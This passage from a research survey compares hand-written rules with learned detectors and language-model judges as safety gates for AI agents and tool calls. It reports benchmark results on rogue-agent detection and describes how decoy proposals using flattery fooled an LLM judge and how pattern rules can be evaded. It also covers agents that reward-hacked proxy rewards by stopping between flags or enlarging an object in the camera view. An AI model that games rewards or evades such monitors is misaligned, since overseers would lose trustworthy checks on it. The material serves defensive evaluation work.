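In this condition, *d* is the detected distance, ε is the largest possible error in that distance, *v* is the speed, *B* is the strongest braking and *T* is the time until the next decision. The condition means the vehicle can accelerate at *a* until the next decision, then brake as hard as possible, and still stop in time. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and decides once a second. If it holds its speed, it covers 10 metres before the next decision and another 10 while braking, so *d* − ε must exceed 20 metres. With a detector that can be wrong by up to 2 metres, the gate lets the car hold its speed only if the detected distance exceeds 22 metres.

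In four simulated tasks, ordinary agents took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training, and agents with the gate took none. The gate hardly affected the reward in three tasks and nearly doubled it in the fourth, in which a car must follow another at a set distance.

The safety theorem assumes that the detector finds every relevant object and places it within ε of its true position. A larger ε makes the gate more cautious about objects it has detected, but it does not protect a pedestrian the detector missed. The assumption was easy to meet in these tasks because the objects always had the same size and appearance. Hunt and colleagues recommend making the detector robust to attack as the next step.

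On more realistic images, a learned detector can be far from meeting such an assumption. In *CDE*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robot arms with wrist cameras and compared the target-object pixels marked by the simulator with those marked by a general-purpose vision-language model. Agreement, measured as the area both marked divided by the area either marked, was 0.91 for an object to be lifted, 0.66 for a switch, 0.23 for a microwave, 0.17 for a cabinet and 0.007 for a knob.

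The arms often succeeded anyway. Every method did well on the cabinet, despite the poor agreement there. Mao and colleagues' own method uses the marked pixels only as a training target, and it succeeded at least 70% of the time on every task, even when the markings were artificially corrupted to 25% accuracy. Good performance on a task is weak evidence that its variables are accurate. A gate tolerates less error because it has to act on the value it receives.

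### Written rules and model judgement on tool calls

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) provides the starkest comparison for language-model agents. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The paper describes a gate that runs in the core of an operating system and applies six checks to each tool call. Five are hand-written: the format of the call, the agent's level of trust, a rate limit, a search for phrases typical of attacks, and 12 policy principles. The sixth uses a 7-billion-parameter language model to classify the call as dangerous or not, by comparing the model's scores for the two answers. Son tested the gate on 37 dangerous and 64 harmless calls, with some of the checks switched off.

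| Checks in use | Dangerous calls caught, of 37 | Harmless calls blocked, of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 30 | 9 |
| All except the phrase search | 31 | 9 |
| All except the model's judgement | 10 | 9 |
| All except the phrase search and the model's judgement | 9 | 9 |

(The last two figures in the right-hand column are derived from Son's overall scores.) The model's judgement tripled the number of dangerous calls caught without increasing false blocks. Son attributes the nine false blocks to a cautious default setting, but they persist when the model is switched off, so the written checks probably cause them.

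The written checks caught 10 of 37, but the sample is so small that their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 43%. Son also wrote and labelled all the test calls. As an example of what the model adds, it recognised a command that overwrites a disk with zeros, which matched none of the attack phrases. However, it missed a loop that hides every file on a website by renaming it.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) made a larger comparison, using about 170 written rules that search the text of an action for dangerous patterns. On 630 actions of a familiar kind, the rules gave the right verdict 95.4% of the time, better than any language model judging alone. This test overstates the rules' accuracy, because whenever one of its actions exposed a gap, the developers added a rule and kept the action in the test. On 189 actions outside the rules' usual range, many involving cloud services, their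 accuracy fell to 48.1%. They missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions and flagged 22.4% of the harmless ones. On the same actions, three strong language models were right about 84–85% of the time, missed 1–5% of the dangerous ones and flagged at most 7% of the harmless ones.

Yang wrote an extra set of rules for cloud services, which raised accuracy on the 189 actions only from 48% to 56% and changed nothing for databases, software dependencies or monitoring. Yang's explanation is that dangerous and harmless actions can look the same. An engineer fixing a fault and a thief may type the same command to read a stored password, so no pattern in the command can separate them.

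As with Ray's paired tool calls, a language model that receives only the command can't distinguish identical commands issued for different reasons either. An open repair ticket might distinguish them, and code can read a ticket more reliably than a model can guess a motive. Yang's results are evidence against relying on patterns in text, but they provide little evidence about checks like those of Hong and colleagues, which compare a tool call with a company's records.

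Pattern rules also did badly in *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents. They caught 86% of the rogue behaviour but raised false alarms on 78% of the rest. A language-model judge caught 95.4% and raised false alarms on 5.6%. If 8.1% of behaviour is rogue, as in the test set, only 9% of the rules' alarms are correct, compared with 60% of the judge's.

Unlike code, however, a language model can be persuaded to give a wrong verdict. *Local-First RSI* (2026) compares two gates that decide which proposed improvements to an agent to keep. Some proposals were decoys that made no improvement and used flattery, the grader's own vocabulary or long summaries to impress a judge. Code that compared the agent's output with stored test data accepted none of 11 decoys, while a language-model judge accepted eight. The judge also failed to select the one real improvement in all three runs.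 Eleven decoys are too few to estimate an error rate, but this weakness is serious for any gate that reads text an attacker can write.

### Exact values of the wrong quantity

Hand-written variables fail when they leave out something the agent needs. The SCoBot concepts describe objects, so they leave out the walls of the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. In Boxing, when Delfosse and colleagues removed the concepts they considered unimportant, the agent's score fell from 97 to 69, while an agent trained on the screen scored 90. The removed concepts included each boxer's previous position, which the agent may have needed to follow movement.

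A variable can also be a precise measurement but only a proxy for what its designer cares about. In Skiing, the agent should pass between pairs of flags, but the game rewards this only at the end, so Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance from the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between them and stay there. After they added a reward for speed, its score reached about 83% of the way from a random player's to a human's.

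Mao and colleagues had a similar problem with a reward for the number of pixels that the target object fills in the camera image. This number is easy to compute and grows as the arm approaches the object, but some arms learned to make the object look as large as possible instead of using the object. When the researchers replaced their own method's usual reward with this one, success on the lifting task fell from 95% to 48%, although performance on the kitchen tasks stayed about the same.

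Both quantities were rewards, which an agent tries to increase, so the flaws soon became obvious. The same mistake in a gate could stay hidden for longer. For example, a rule that judged a pedestrian's distance by height in the image would treat a nearby child like an adult further away. The code would work as written, and testing it on adults would not reveal the problem.

### The two kinds of extraction side by side

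The table compares the two kinds of extraction on the questions that matter to a rule-writer.

| Question | Learned extraction | Hand-written extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage: does the value carry extra information? | Often, especially if it is a score or a vector | No, if the code computes exactly the named property |
| Coverage: what can the rule refer to? | Anything people can illustrate with examples, including tone and intent | Only what a record, sensor or simulator already contains |
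| Intervention: does overwriting the value change the system's behaviour? | Sometimes, and only a test can tell | Yes, if the system decides from the value, as a SCoBot does; otherwise it changes only the gate's verdict |
| Meaning: does the value match its name? | Only labels or other outside evidence can show this | Anyone can read the definition, but it may be a poor proxy |
| Type of error | Misses and false alarms at a measurable rate, which an attacker can raise | The same mistake in every similar case until someone corrects the code |
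| Cost of a new rule | Minutes if the detectors exist; otherwise new examples, training and calibration (GAVEL used 300 examples per element) | A few lines if the data exist; otherwise a new sensor, form or database field |
| New inputs | Accuracy can fall without warning, though large models often cope well | Reliable while the records keep their format; text patterns fail on new wording |

Written checks are also faster. In Son's gate, the five written checks and the log entry take about 11 millionths of a second per call, while the model's judgement takes about a third of a second. Reddy and colleagues point out that written gates are also reproducible, so an auditor can rerun a disputed decision and get the same answer.

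### Combining them

A system can combine the two by feeding learned values into a hand-written rule, as Hunt and colleagues do. The learned values are then the weakest premise, however carefully the proof about braking distances has been checked. The shop and airline gates written in Lean had the same weakness wherever a language model supplied the value for customer consent. Probabilistic shields also have it when the detector's probabilities are wrong.

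Alternatively, a written rule and a learned judge can each check the action separately, so that a violation gets through only if both miss it. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this on 560 actions that a gate should block, drawn from the two sets described above and a third. The written rules missed 13.4% and one language-model judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Adding a second judge to the first gave much less protection than its accuracy suggests, because the two judges tended to overlook the same actions. Each missed 10.5% alone, and together they missed 5.2%, almost five times the rate expected from independent errors.

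When either check can block an action, false alarms from both also accumulate. In an evaluation of the first version of Yang's system, also called *AgentTrust* (2026), adding a judge to the rules cut misses on the 630 familiar actions from 6.4% to 0.3% but raised false alarms from 2.1% to 4.8%.

The low joint miss rate also depends on how well the rules detect dangerous actions. They missed 53% of the unfamiliar ones, and at that rate they let through about half of whatever the judge overlooks. Yang did not test attackers who adapt to the gate, and warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, which would leave only the learned judge to catch it.
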